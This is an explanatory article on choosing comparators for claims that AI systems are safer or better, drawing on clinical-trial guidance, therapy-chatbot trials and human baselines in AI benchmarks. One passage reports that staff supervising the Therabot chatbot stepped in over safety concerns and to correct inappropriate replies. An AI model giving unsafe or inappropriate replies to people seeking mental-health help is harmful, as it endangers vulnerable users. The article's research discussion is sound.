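# Choosing the right comparator when claiming AI systems are safer or better

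## What is a comparator, and how does it change a claim?

People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems often describe a system as safer, faster or more accurate, but they often don't name the comparator. The comparator is the person, system or practice with which they compare the AI system's results. A company that advertises "40% fewer errors" has counted errors with its own system and with something else, and the 40% depends on both counts.

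The usual comparators are a person working alone, a person with the usual tools (the software, references and help that people doing the task normally have), an older system, a person working with the new AI, and no service at all. A person working with the new AI is the right comparator when, for example, a hospital already pairs its clinicians with the AI and wants to know what it would lose by removing the clinicians. No service is the right comparator when a clinic has scans and nobody to read them.

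### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Suppose that clinicians and AI systems read the same set of scans, and that researchers count the wrong readings.

| Who reads the scans (invented figures) | Errors per 100 cases | The new AI alone makes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 10 | 4 fewer (40% fewer) |
| Clinician with existing software | 5 | 1 more (20% more) |
| Earlier AI alone | 8 | 2 fewer (25% fewer) |
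| New AI alone | 6 | – |
| Clinician with new AI | 4 | 2 more (50% more) |

The new AI makes 40% fewer errors than a clinician alone, 20% more than a clinician with existing software, and 25% fewer than the earlier AI. All three claims are true. But if a hospital's clinicians already use the software, and the hospital gives their work to the new AI because it makes "40% fewer errors", its errors will rise from 5 to 6 per 100.

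The table uses two measures. With *R* standing for the error rate:

absolute difference = *R*(new) − *R*(comparator)

relative difference = (*R*(new) − *R*(comparator)) ÷ *R*(comparator)

Against the clinician alone, the absolute difference is 6 − 10 = −4 errors per 100 cases, and the relative difference is −4 ÷ 10, or −40%. Because we divide by the comparator's error rate, swapping which of the two is the comparator changes the size of the percentage as well as its sign. For example, the new AI makes 20% more errors than the clinician with software, while the clinician with software makes about 17% fewer than the new AI.

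The table has no row for having no service at all, because there is no error rate when nobody reads the scans. Comparing the system with no service requires a different outcome, such as how many patients get the right treatment in time. On that outcome, a system with 6 errors per 100 might do a great deal of good, or it might do harm if its errors send healthy people into surgery.

### Absolute and relative differences

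A relative difference does not show the absolute size of a change. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, a paper about teaching these measures, gives the standard example of two risks, one falling from 10% to 5% and the other from 2% to 1%. Both fall by 50%, but the first falls by 5 percentage points and the second by 1. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* that readers can also misread a relative change. A 50% increase on a risk of 10% gives 15%, but a reader may take it to mean 60%.

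The choice of measure changes what people conclude, even when they are professionals. Farmer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors judged a new drug that reduced deaths. When the doctors saw the benefit as a 2-point absolute reduction, 68% agreed that the drug was effective, compared with 94% when they saw the same benefit as a relative reduction.

In March 2019, Farmer and colleagues worked with BBC News on an experiment using a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that eating mushrooms lowered the risk "by 50%", and others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The analysis covered 1,093 readers. When readers who had seen only the 50% estimated the underlying risks, their median guesses were close, at 17 and 9 in 100. But their individual guesses for the higher risk were off by 16 points on average, against fewer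 than 6 points for readers who had seen the absolute figures. This comparison is a little unfair, because readers of the absolute version only had to remember the numbers, but readers given only a relative figure do have to guess the comparator's error rate.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for one type of medical trial, notes that relative figures tend to be more stable than absolute ones across different levels of starting risk, so they carry over better to a place where that risk is higher or lower. It also warns that relative figures can overstate an effect when the outcome is rare, and recommends giving both relative and absolute figures. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* says past reviews found both in only 8% to 20% of trial reports.

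### The counterfactual

A comparator is used to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. Medicine makes this idea precise. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes a treatment's effect by comparing the outcome under that treatment with "what would have happened to the same subjects under alternative treatment". Researchers can't observe the same patient under both conditions at the same time, so they estimate the unobserved outcome from a control group, the part of a study that receives the comparator.

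The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments that measure how AI affects human performance, lists "counterfactual" and "comparator" under a single heading. The two are the same in a well-planned trial, but elsewhere they often differ, and much of the trouble with claims about AI seems to come from that difference. In the invented example, a study might compare the new AI with clinicians working alone, allocate the scans at random and score every reading carefully. For a hospital that already has the software, the study's comparator is the clinician alone, but the counterfactual is the clinician with software. The study is sound, but its result applies to hospitals where clinicians work without the software.

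The counterfactual can also shift during a study. In drug trials, patients sometimes take additional medicines. FDA guidance distinguishes between a treatment's effect regardless of which other therapies patients use and the effect it would have if no additional medicine were available. The same problem arises in AI trials when members of the control group use a chatbot on their own phones. In that case, comparing the groups as they actually behaved shows what the assigned tool adds when people already use chatbots. Estimating what it adds over no AI at all requires a different analysis and usually stronger assumptions.

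Some writers use "baseline" to mean a control group, and others use it to mean a measurement of the same people before they got the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cautions that the earlier measurement cannot replace a control group. If a department's errors fall from 10 to 7 per 100 in the year after it installs an AI system, the fall also reflects the effects of anything else that changed that year, such as new scanners or new staff.

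Even a perfect counterfactual supports only a claim of "safer", which is weaker than "safe". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers often have to argue that an AI system is "no worse than baseline", although nobody ever formally certified the human or automated baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, also acknowledge that organisations tend to accept existing processes because no major failure has occurred or because nothing better exists. They defend comparison because, for many decisions, such as scoring grant applications, nobody knows the right answers, so nobody can calculate how often either process goes wrong. The difference between the two may be all that anyone can estimate. That seems right, but it doesn't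 protect a buyer whose existing process was already bad.

### The rest of the claim

A comparative claim about AI needs to specify the comparator, along with the system and its version, the outcome, the people and setting, the unit of exposure, and the period. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template sentence with blanks for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the counterfactual and the study period. The FDA guidance has a similar list for medicines. Claims about AI also need two further items, the exact version of the system and the unit of exposure.

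The version matters because the product can change under the same name. Lee and colleagues note that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A result from March may therefore describe a system that is no longer available to customers in June.

The choice of outcome measure can determine which side looks better. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, includes one in which the AI found 70 of 76 cases of disease and local radiologists found 25. Among the 3,629 people without the disease, the AI raised 198 false alarms and the radiologists raised 25. The review correctly lists the AI as superior on sensitivity, the share of real cases detected. Whether it was better overall depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Chen and colleagues propose a strict rule that one system beats another only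 if it is no worse on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Under that rule, neither the AI nor the radiologists come out ahead on these two measures.

People and setting matter because, as *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) says, accuracy "is not a fixed property" of a test but varies with where and how people use it. The comparator's performance varies in the same way, yet authors tend to describe the comparator less carefully than the new thing. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the handbook to the main reporting standard for randomised trials, cites a review of 214 trials in children in which descriptions of standard care scored 5.8 on a completeness checklist, against 8.5 for the treatments under test. The handbook also asks authors to make clear whether the group that got the new treatment kept its usual care as well. The invented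 table doesn't make this clear, because "Clinician with new AI" could mean that the existing software stayed on or that someone switched it off. If it stayed on, the drop from 5 errors to 4 shows the effect of adding the AI to the software; if it was switched off, the drop shows the effect of replacing the software with the AI.

The unit of exposure is whatever the claim counts by, such as a case, a mile or a user. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that accidents such as a chatbot's harmful health advice are likely to grow with the number of users, so a low rate per user can still produce a large total number of accidents. In the invented example, suppose the hospital's clinicians read 1,000 scans a year with the existing software and make 50 errors. With the new AI they work faster, read 2,000 scans and make 80 errors. Errors per case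 have fallen by a fifth, but errors per year have risen by 60%. Whether that is better or worse depends on what used to happen to the additional 1,000 patients. If no one read their scans before, the right comparator for them is no service.

The CONSORT handbook calls for reporting a trial's dates because routine care keeps changing, and a comparator from three years ago used the tools available then. Both sides also need to be observed for the same length of time. FDA guidance warns against mistaking a difference in the length of observation for an effect of the treatment, which is easy to do when one side has a decade of records and the other has a few months.

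### Matching the comparator to the question

The right comparator depends on the decision that someone has to make. Researchers on medical tests worked this out well before current AI systems existed. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) complained that most studies of a new test did not compare it with existing tests. They proposed that researchers first settle what the new test is for. It may replace an existing test, come before the existing test to identify who needs it (triage), or come after the existing tests as an add-on.

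The role changes both the comparison and the standard for success. A replacement has to match or beat the existing test, ideally in the same patients, but a triage test doesn't. For example, the Ottawa ankle rules, a short checklist for injured ankles, spare some patients an X-ray, but nobody expects them to diagnose fractures better than an X-ray would. Researchers need to know how many fractures the checklist misses and how many X-rays it saves. Korevaar and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a triage test that catches 99.9% of people with a disease but correctly clears only 30% of those without it. It would probably be hopeless as a replacement because of its many false alarms. It could be very useful for triage, because it would spare almost a third of people without the disease any further testing and miss only one in a thousand people who have it.

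The same reasoning carries over to AI:

| Question | Comparator | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system do the task? | A person working alone | 6 errors against 10: yes |
| Should it replace current practice? | Current practice, with its usual tools | 6 against 5: no, on errors alone |
| Should it be added to current practice? | Current practice without it | 4 against 5: one error fewer per 100 |
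| Does releasing it add danger? | The world without the release, including systems already available | The error rates give no answer |

The table omits the earlier AI because developers, not buyers, usually need to know whether a new version is better than the last. A buyer needs that comparison only if they currently use the earlier AI. The last row concerns what AI policy researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline. A count of misread scans is irrelevant to that risk.

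Researchers on medical AI have not settled on any one of these comparisons. *The Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Applied to 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* covers 24 studies of AI for diagnosing heart attacks and related conditions. Eight compared their system with expert clinicians, six with conventional software or scoring rules, and three with other AI systems, while six made no comparison. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* found a direct comparison with physicians in only 8 of 71 studies. Averaging results across such studies would mix answers to several questions.

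The most useful designs measure several arrangements on the same cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found 67 diagnostic studies that compared people working with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. A hospital can use a study that reports all three results to weigh both adding the system and replacing people with it, provided that the people without AI had the same tools as its own staff.

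## What did clinical trials learn about choosing a control group?

Drug regulators had to decide which comparators to accept long before anyone tested today's AI on patients, and they wrote down their reasoning. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) is the US edition of a guideline, usually called ICH E10, that the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) developed with regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States. It covers drug trials, but much of its reasoning applies to any claim that something new is better than something old. Each kind of control group suits some questions but not others.

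### Five kinds of control group

| Control group | What its members get | What the comparison can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | A dummy that looks like the new drug | Whether the drug works, and how well | Whether it beats existing drugs |
| No treatment | Nothing in place of the new treatment | Whether people do better with the treatment | How much of the benefit comes from expecting it |
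| Different dose | More or less of the same drug | How the effect changes with the dose | Whether any dose works, if all do equally well |
| Active control | An existing effective treatment | Which treatment is better | How much better either is than nothing |
| External control | Whatever patients outside the trial got, often years earlier | Very large effects on a predictable disease | Whether the two sets of patients differed in other ways |

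A placebo group controls for the placebo effect, which is the improvement that comes from believing one is being treated, and for other causes of improvement too. People often join trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. They also get attention from the staff, and some take other medicines. All of this happens in both groups, so it doesn't explain a difference between them. Patients on a placebo may still get real treatment. In an add-on trial, everyone takes the standard drug plus either the new drug or a placebo.

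When the control group gets no treatment, participants and staff know who is getting the new treatment. Participants who know they are getting it may report feeling better because they expect to. The FDA therefore recommends this design only when researchers can't disguise the treatment and can expect objective outcomes. Researchers can rarely disguise talking therapies, but the main outcome in these trials is usually the patient's own subjective rating of their symptoms.

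External controls are the weakest of the five. Untreated patients from old records tend to do worse than the untreated group in a randomised trial, possibly because trials admit healthier people. A new drug can therefore look better than no treatment even if it has no effect. The design works when the effect is fast and dramatic, as with general anaesthesia. The FDA also counts simple before-and-after studies as externally controlled.

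The other designs normally use randomisation, which assigns patients to groups by chance. This prevents systematic differences between the groups, including differences in things nobody thought to measure. It also raises an ethical question, since a patient may be assigned to the worse treatment. The usual answer is equipoise, which means that doctors and patients should be genuinely uncertain which option is better. *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties*, by Howard Mann and Benjamin Djulbegovic in the James Lind Library, gives the example of a British trial planned in 1946. Patients with tuberculosis of the lungs got bed rest, and half of them also got the new drug streptomycin. Giving the other half bed rest alone was acceptable because no treatment for the disease had yet proved useful in a controlled trial.

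### Superiority and non-inferiority

Researchers can use an active control to support two claims. In a superiority trial, they try to show that the new treatment is better than the old one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that it is at most slightly worse, which is worth knowing if it is cheaper, safer or easier to take. Before a non-inferiority trial starts, they choose a margin, the largest shortfall they will tolerate. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data. The new treatment passes only if the interval contains no shortfall as large as the margin.

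Suppose an existing antibiotic cures 80% of patients and the margin is 6 percentage points. The table shows four hypothetical results.

| Cured by the new drug | Patients per group | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1,400 | −2 (−5 to +1) | Non-inferior |
| 78% | 260 | −2 (−9 to +5) | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 77% | 3,200 | −3 (−5 to −1) | Non-inferior, but worse |
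| 84% | 1,400 | +4 (+1 to +7) | Superior |

The same cure rate of 78% passes in a large trial and fails in a small one, because the small trial can't rule out a shortfall of 9 points. The drug that cures 77% is both non-inferior and worse. The trial has found a real loss, but one that the researchers had agreed to accept. (If researchers then compare the next drug with this one, the losses can add up. Statisticians call this kind of baseline creep "biocreep".)

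The researchers can't set the margin wherever they like. FDA's rule is that it must not exceed the smallest effect that the old drug would reliably have over a placebo. Suppose that earlier trials put that effect at 12 points or more. The new drug's advantage over a placebo is then the sum of two differences:

new − placebo = (new − old) + (old − placebo)

If the trial rules out a shortfall of 6 points against the old drug, and the old drug beats a placebo by at least 12, the new drug must beat a placebo by more than 6, even though the trial had no placebo group. With a margin of 15, a drug could pass and still be worse than a placebo. A margin of 12 would show only that the new drug has some effect. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin because they want the new drug to keep a good part of the old drug's benefit.

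### When the comparator didn't work either

This calculation assumes that the old drug beat a placebo by 12 points in the new trial, as it did in the earlier ones. But suppose the doctors diagnosed carelessly and most of the patients had viral infections, which antibiotics don't cure. About the same share of each group would recover, the difference would be close to zero, and the new drug would pass even if it were useless. Such a trial lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or useless one.

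Finding one treatment superior demonstrates a trial's assay sensitivity, but a trial that finds two treatments similar needs outside evidence that it could have detected a difference. The FDA asks for earlier trials in which the old drug reliably showed an effect, and then for a new trial that closely matches them in its patients, doses, other treatments and outcomes measured. If the old drug's cure rate in the new trial is unusually high or low, something important has probably changed from the earlier trials.

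Non-inferiority trials also give their sponsors weaker reasons to be careful. Missed doses and wrong diagnoses shrink the difference between treatments, which hurts a company trying to show a difference but can help one trying to show that the difference is small. Imprecise measurement, however, makes the non-inferiority margin harder to meet because it widens the confidence interval.

FDA lists depression and anxiety among the conditions for which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials. Finding that a new depression treatment is "as good as" an existing one therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the new one works. To address this, FDA prefers a three-group trial that compares the new treatment, the existing treatment and a placebo. If the existing treatment beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect, so the comparison between the two treatments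 is informative.

AI evaluations can have the same problem. Suppose an AI system is said to read scans "as well as radiologists", but the test scans were so easy that a first-year student would have got them right. That test couldn't be used to distinguish a good reader from a poor one.

### How to choose a comparator that flatters

Mann and Djulbegovic use the term comparator bias for trials that include a treatment already known to be worse than the alternatives. Randomisation doesn't remove this bias. The result will mislead even if the groups are perfectly balanced and the measurements perfectly accurate.

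A trial can make a new treatment look better by comparing it with a placebo when good treatments exist. The James Lind Library essay cites a review of 102 trials of biologic drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, 81 of which used placebos. Of the 63 trials in patients with highly active disease, 54 gave the control group a placebo or a treatment already known not to work. As a result, 9,224 of 13,095 control patients went without treatment that might have helped them.

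An active comparator can also make a new drug look better than it is if the comparator is obsolete. Three of four large industry-sponsored trials of newer blood-pressure drugs used atenolol as the comparator, although another established drug had already proved better. The wrong dose can also bias a trial, since the old drug looks less effective if the dose is too low and less safe if it is too high. In eight trials of newer schizophrenia drugs, sponsored by three companies, the comparator was haloperidol at a fixed high dose of 20 mg a day. Patients on the newer drugs predictably had fewer of the movement problems that haloperidol causes. Researchers can also deliver the old treatment badly, for example by giving the new drug into a vein and the old one as a tablet that the gut absorbs poorly.

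The clearest example concerns the safety of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that can raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, compared them with two older painkillers. Against diclofenac, the relative risk of heart attacks and strokes was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.05, so there was no clear difference. Against naproxen, it was 1.57, a 57% higher risk. Diclofenac appears to carry a similar risk to COX-2 inhibitors, so a company that compared its COX-2 inhibitor only with diclofenac could truthfully report finding no added risk.

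Developers of AI systems can similarly compare a new system with last year's model, with a rival's model given a careless prompt, or with people who don't have their usual software. They can also choose a weak comparator without intending to mislead. Mann and Djulbegovic cite a survey in which fewer than half of recent trial authors had known about the relevant reviews of earlier evidence when they designed their studies. Mann and Djulbegovic recommend starting from such a review and involving patients and clinicians in the choice of comparator.

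### Purpose and ethics

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) brought together a panel to settle arguments about comparators in research on therapy, exercise, smoking and other behaviour. The panel unanimously agreed that the best comparator is the one that best serves the main purpose of the trial (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*).

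To find out whether a treatment works at all, researchers can compare it with a waiting list or no treatment. To find out whether it beats what people can already get, they need to compare it with the care patients would otherwise have received, or with an established treatment. To find out why it works, they need a comparator that resembles the treatment but lacks the supposed active ingredient. A comparator that suits one of these purposes is unlikely to suit the others. The panel adds that many complaints about a comparator are really objections to the trial's research question, and that critics would do better to say so.

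The right purpose for a trial can change as a treatment matures. Freedland and colleagues describe an argument that early trials should use comparators that are easy to beat, because a hard test could lead researchers to abandon a promising treatment before anyone has refined it, and that later trials should use harder ones, because by then the greater danger is that clinics adopt a useless treatment.

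Researchers applying this rule also have a duty to the people in the trial. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known statement of ethics for medical research, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. It makes exceptions when no proven treatment exists, or when there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The FDA similarly lets researchers ask informed volunteers to put up with some discomfort on a placebo, but generally doesn't let them withhold a treatment that prevents death or lasting damage.

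Sometimes the control group that would best answer a trial's question is unethical to use. FDA gives the example of drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. A placebo group would be unethical, but a non-inferiority trial would be hard to interpret, because hospitals now also reopen arteries by other means and nobody knows how much the old clot-dissolving drugs add to that. In such cases, the panel advises changing the question, because a more acceptable comparator doesn't help if it can't answer the original one. FDA suggests some ways to avoid the problem, such as adding the new drug to standard care or moving patients to an effective treatment as soon as they get worse.

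The panel's rule seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't specify whose purpose should count. A developer may sincerely want to know whether its product works at all, and a comparison with a waiting list answers that. A patient choosing between the product and a therapist needs to know which works better. A sponsor can therefore defend an easy comparator by choosing an easy question. The duty to use the best proven treatment is a useful check on that, but it isn't enough on its own. For depression, a trial that compares a new treatment only with the best proven one may be unable to show that either of them worked.

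### What a waiting list does to the result

Psychotherapy research faces all of these problems at once. Many trials use a waiting list, in which the control group gets the same therapy after the final measurements. This seems like a fair way to find out what happens without treatment, and everybody gets the therapy in the end.

However, a waiting list seems to be worse than no treatment. Freedland and colleagues cite two network meta-analyses, one on depression and one on social anxiety, in which people on waiting lists improved less than people assigned to no treatment or to a placebo. (A network meta-analysis can compare groups that never appeared in the same trial by linking trials through the comparators they share.) The title of the depression study suggests that a waiting list may be a "nocebo", a placebo that makes people worse. A plausible reason is that people who know help is coming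 put off looking for it elsewhere. Whatever the reason, the same therapy will look more effective when compared with a waiting list than with no treatment.

"Usual care" is harder to interpret, because it can mean regular sessions with a good therapist or almost nothing. Many trials instead use an attention control, which gives people a similar amount of contact without the special content of the therapy. Attention controls are usually harder to beat than a waiting list, but they can differ from the therapy in more than content. One trial of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, in effect compared two different treatments. The control group got lessons about depression that were 30 minutes shorter than the therapy sessions, and 73% of the control group completed at least 12 of the 16 sessions, compared with 87% of the therapy group.

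### Therapy chatbots

In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot. The trial had 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while 104 stayed on a waiting list, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's summary for clinicians.

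On a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Clinicians regard a fall of 5 points as meaningful for a patient, and the Therabot group's average exceeded that. But the waiting-list group's scores fell more than 40% as much without the chatbot, so the trial's estimate of Therabot's effect is 3.5 points. The estimate would probably be smaller against a control group that improves more than a waiting list does.

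Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the university's announcement, introduced the trial as having 106 participants, which is the size of the Therabot group alone. It also reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. The researchers did not assign any participants to a professional. According to National Elf Service, they compared the participants' ratings with those of an outside sample of psychotherapy outpatients. This external control is a much weaker basis for a claim than the trial's randomised comparison of symptoms. The trial also tested Therabot under human supervision. Staff checked its messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

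Trials with active controls have had less impressive results. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups over three weeks. One used a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, one talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and one only filled in questionnaires. The results are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

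ChatMind reduced depression by a *d* of 0.47 compared with the questionnaire group, but the difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT was a negligible 0.03. The chatbot, the participants and the questionnaire were the same in both comparisons, so only the comparator changed the result. ChatGPT's own effect against the questionnaire group was almost as large, at 0.44. A buyer who saw only the 0.47 might pay for a specialised product without knowing that a general one did about as well.

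The trial was a small pilot with 147 people, and it used OpenAI's GPT-4o models, which newer models have long since surpassed. Kuta and colleagues designed it to detect only very large effects, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for ChatMind. A second depression scale showed no significant benefit from either chatbot. The participants were not in psychiatric treatment, so the result may not apply to people with severe depression.

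*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a harder comparator, run in the summer of 2024. The researchers assigned 540 people with raised anxiety or depression scores to either Limbic Care, a generative AI app, or a digital workbook that taught the same CBT course through text, pictures and blank boxes. The comparison therefore isolated what the app's conversation and personalisation added. People given the app opened it 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but the two groups' symptoms improved by about the same amount. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, so they had little reason to choose a comparator that would produce this result.

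The trial found no difference between the app and the workbook, but it doesn't show that they are equally good, because ruling out a difference would require a margin. It also can't show whether both tools helped or neither did, because McFadyen and colleagues recruited people with high scores, which tend to fall by themselves, and had no untreated group for comparison. People who chose to use the app's guided sessions improved more on anxiety, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

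Pooling the trials doesn't solve the problem. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, found a *d* of 0.40 in favour of chatbots for depression across ten studies, and almost no effect on anxiety across eight. The depression results varied between studies by more than chance would explain. Such an average is easy to interpret only if the control groups got similar things, and in this field they often don't. In the first trial of a mental health chatbot, for instance, the control group got information to read. That trial tested Woebot, which was built before generative chatbots, and found a *d* of about 0.44 for depression, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

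### The case for waiting lists

A waiting list can be a reasonable control because many people with depression get no care. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer ones. Waits for mental health services average more than three months. A comparison with a good therapist is of little use to someone who can't see one. A chatbot that is worse than a therapist could still help them a great deal, and a waiting list is close to what they would otherwise get. Freedland and colleagues note that even a US research funder that tells applicants to avoid "nonuse" comparators makes an exception when non-use is a "legitimate and coherent" clinical option.

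This defence supports offering a chatbot to people who would otherwise have nothing, but not replacing a therapist with one or telling patients that the two are comparable. It also depends on people having no other help, which is becoming less common now that anyone with a phone can talk to a general chatbot about their problems. Kuta and colleagues had to instruct their questionnaire group not to use chatbots for psychological help during the three-week trial.

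## When is a person working alone the right baseline?

Developers often describe a new AI system as "human-level" or "superhuman". Both words imply a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task. These people usually work alone, and often without the tools they normally use. Comparing a system with them can be a good way to find out what it can do, but the result depends heavily on who the people were and the conditions they worked under.

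### What "human-level" leaves open

Suppose that an AI system gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The human scores below are invented.

| Comparator (invented figures) | Correct out of 100 | The AI, with 70, gets |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 55 | 15 more |
| Median expert | 70 | The same |
| Best of 20 experts | 82 | 12 fewer |
| Majority vote of five median experts | 84 | 14 fewer |

Depending on the row, someone could truthfully call the same score superhuman, human-level or below human level.

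The panel beats each of its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. If each expert has a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Real experts tend to get the same questions wrong, so a real panel gains less than this. The best expert's score partly reflects luck. If all 20 experts were equally good, the top scorer would still get about 78 on average, and testing more experts would raise that. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer to report the share of people that a system outperforms. They treat the 99th percentile as the mark of matching almost anyone in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

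An AI system's diagnostic score can look adequate or poor depending on which physicians it is compared with. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* describes a meta-analysis of 83 studies in which AI models made the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time on average. They were level with non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points below experts. The models are now old, so these figures are historical. Forecasting claims can be similarly ambiguous. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), "superforecaster-level" can mean as good as the top individual forecasters or as good as the pooled forecast of a group of experts.

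A person's score also depends on the test conditions. Someone who gets a flat fee for a long, dull test may stop trying halfway through, and someone with two minutes per question will do worse than someone with ten. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report at least how much time people had and what resources they could use.

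Researchers can also change the human score by choosing the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of tasks meant to be easy for people, started with 315 candidate tasks. Four people tried each one with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and they got 80.3% right. The researchers then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others, and the same people scored 90.8% on the remaining 136. Selecting tasks this way is reasonable for a test of whether AI fails at things people find easy. But the researchers used the same answers to select the tasks and to score the people, so a new group would probably do a little worse.

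For some tasks, even the answer key is doubtful. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed with the official answer only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An AI that matched the key on every one of those questions would look superhuman, but it would disagree with most people about what counts as supportive.

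### Common faults in human baselines

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations. Citing that review, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) list several widespread faults in these baselines in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*: samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

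Some human baselines consist of only a few people. *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge* compared OpenAI's o4-mini-high with three medical students and one practising physician. The model answered 94% of 200 questions correctly, the students between 38.5% and 47.5%, and the physician 70.5% (confidence interval 63.8% to 76.4%). That interval accounts for chance in which questions came up, but not for differences between physicians, which can't be estimated from one person, so it describes only this physician's performance.

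Some human baselines are assumed without testing anyone. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI and human scores on six benchmarks. For office tasks and household chores, the human score is assumed to be 100% because people routinely do these tasks. But people who can do a task don't do it correctly every time, so the assumed score is higher than a measured one would be.

Faults on the AI side, such as testing outdated models, can be just as misleading. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated large language models. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the tested models with the best model available at the time of each evaluation. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude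 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag is growing by about 4 points a year. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

A headline such as "doctors still beat AI" may therefore mean that doctors beat a cheap model from the year before last. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their evaluation, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. They also point out that a paper's findings about an old model may still hold for newer ones, since nobody has rerun the tests.

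### Scales based on the whole population

Romero and colleagues want to replace the separate human baseline for each benchmark with a common scale based on the world's population. A question's difficulty would depend on the share of people, *p*, who could answer it:

level = −log(*p*) ÷ log(*B*)

*B* is the factor by which the share of people who can answer a question falls with each step up the scale. If *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. An AI system would get a separate level for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. These levels could show that it is far above most people in knowledge but below them in something else, which a single "human-level" label would hide.

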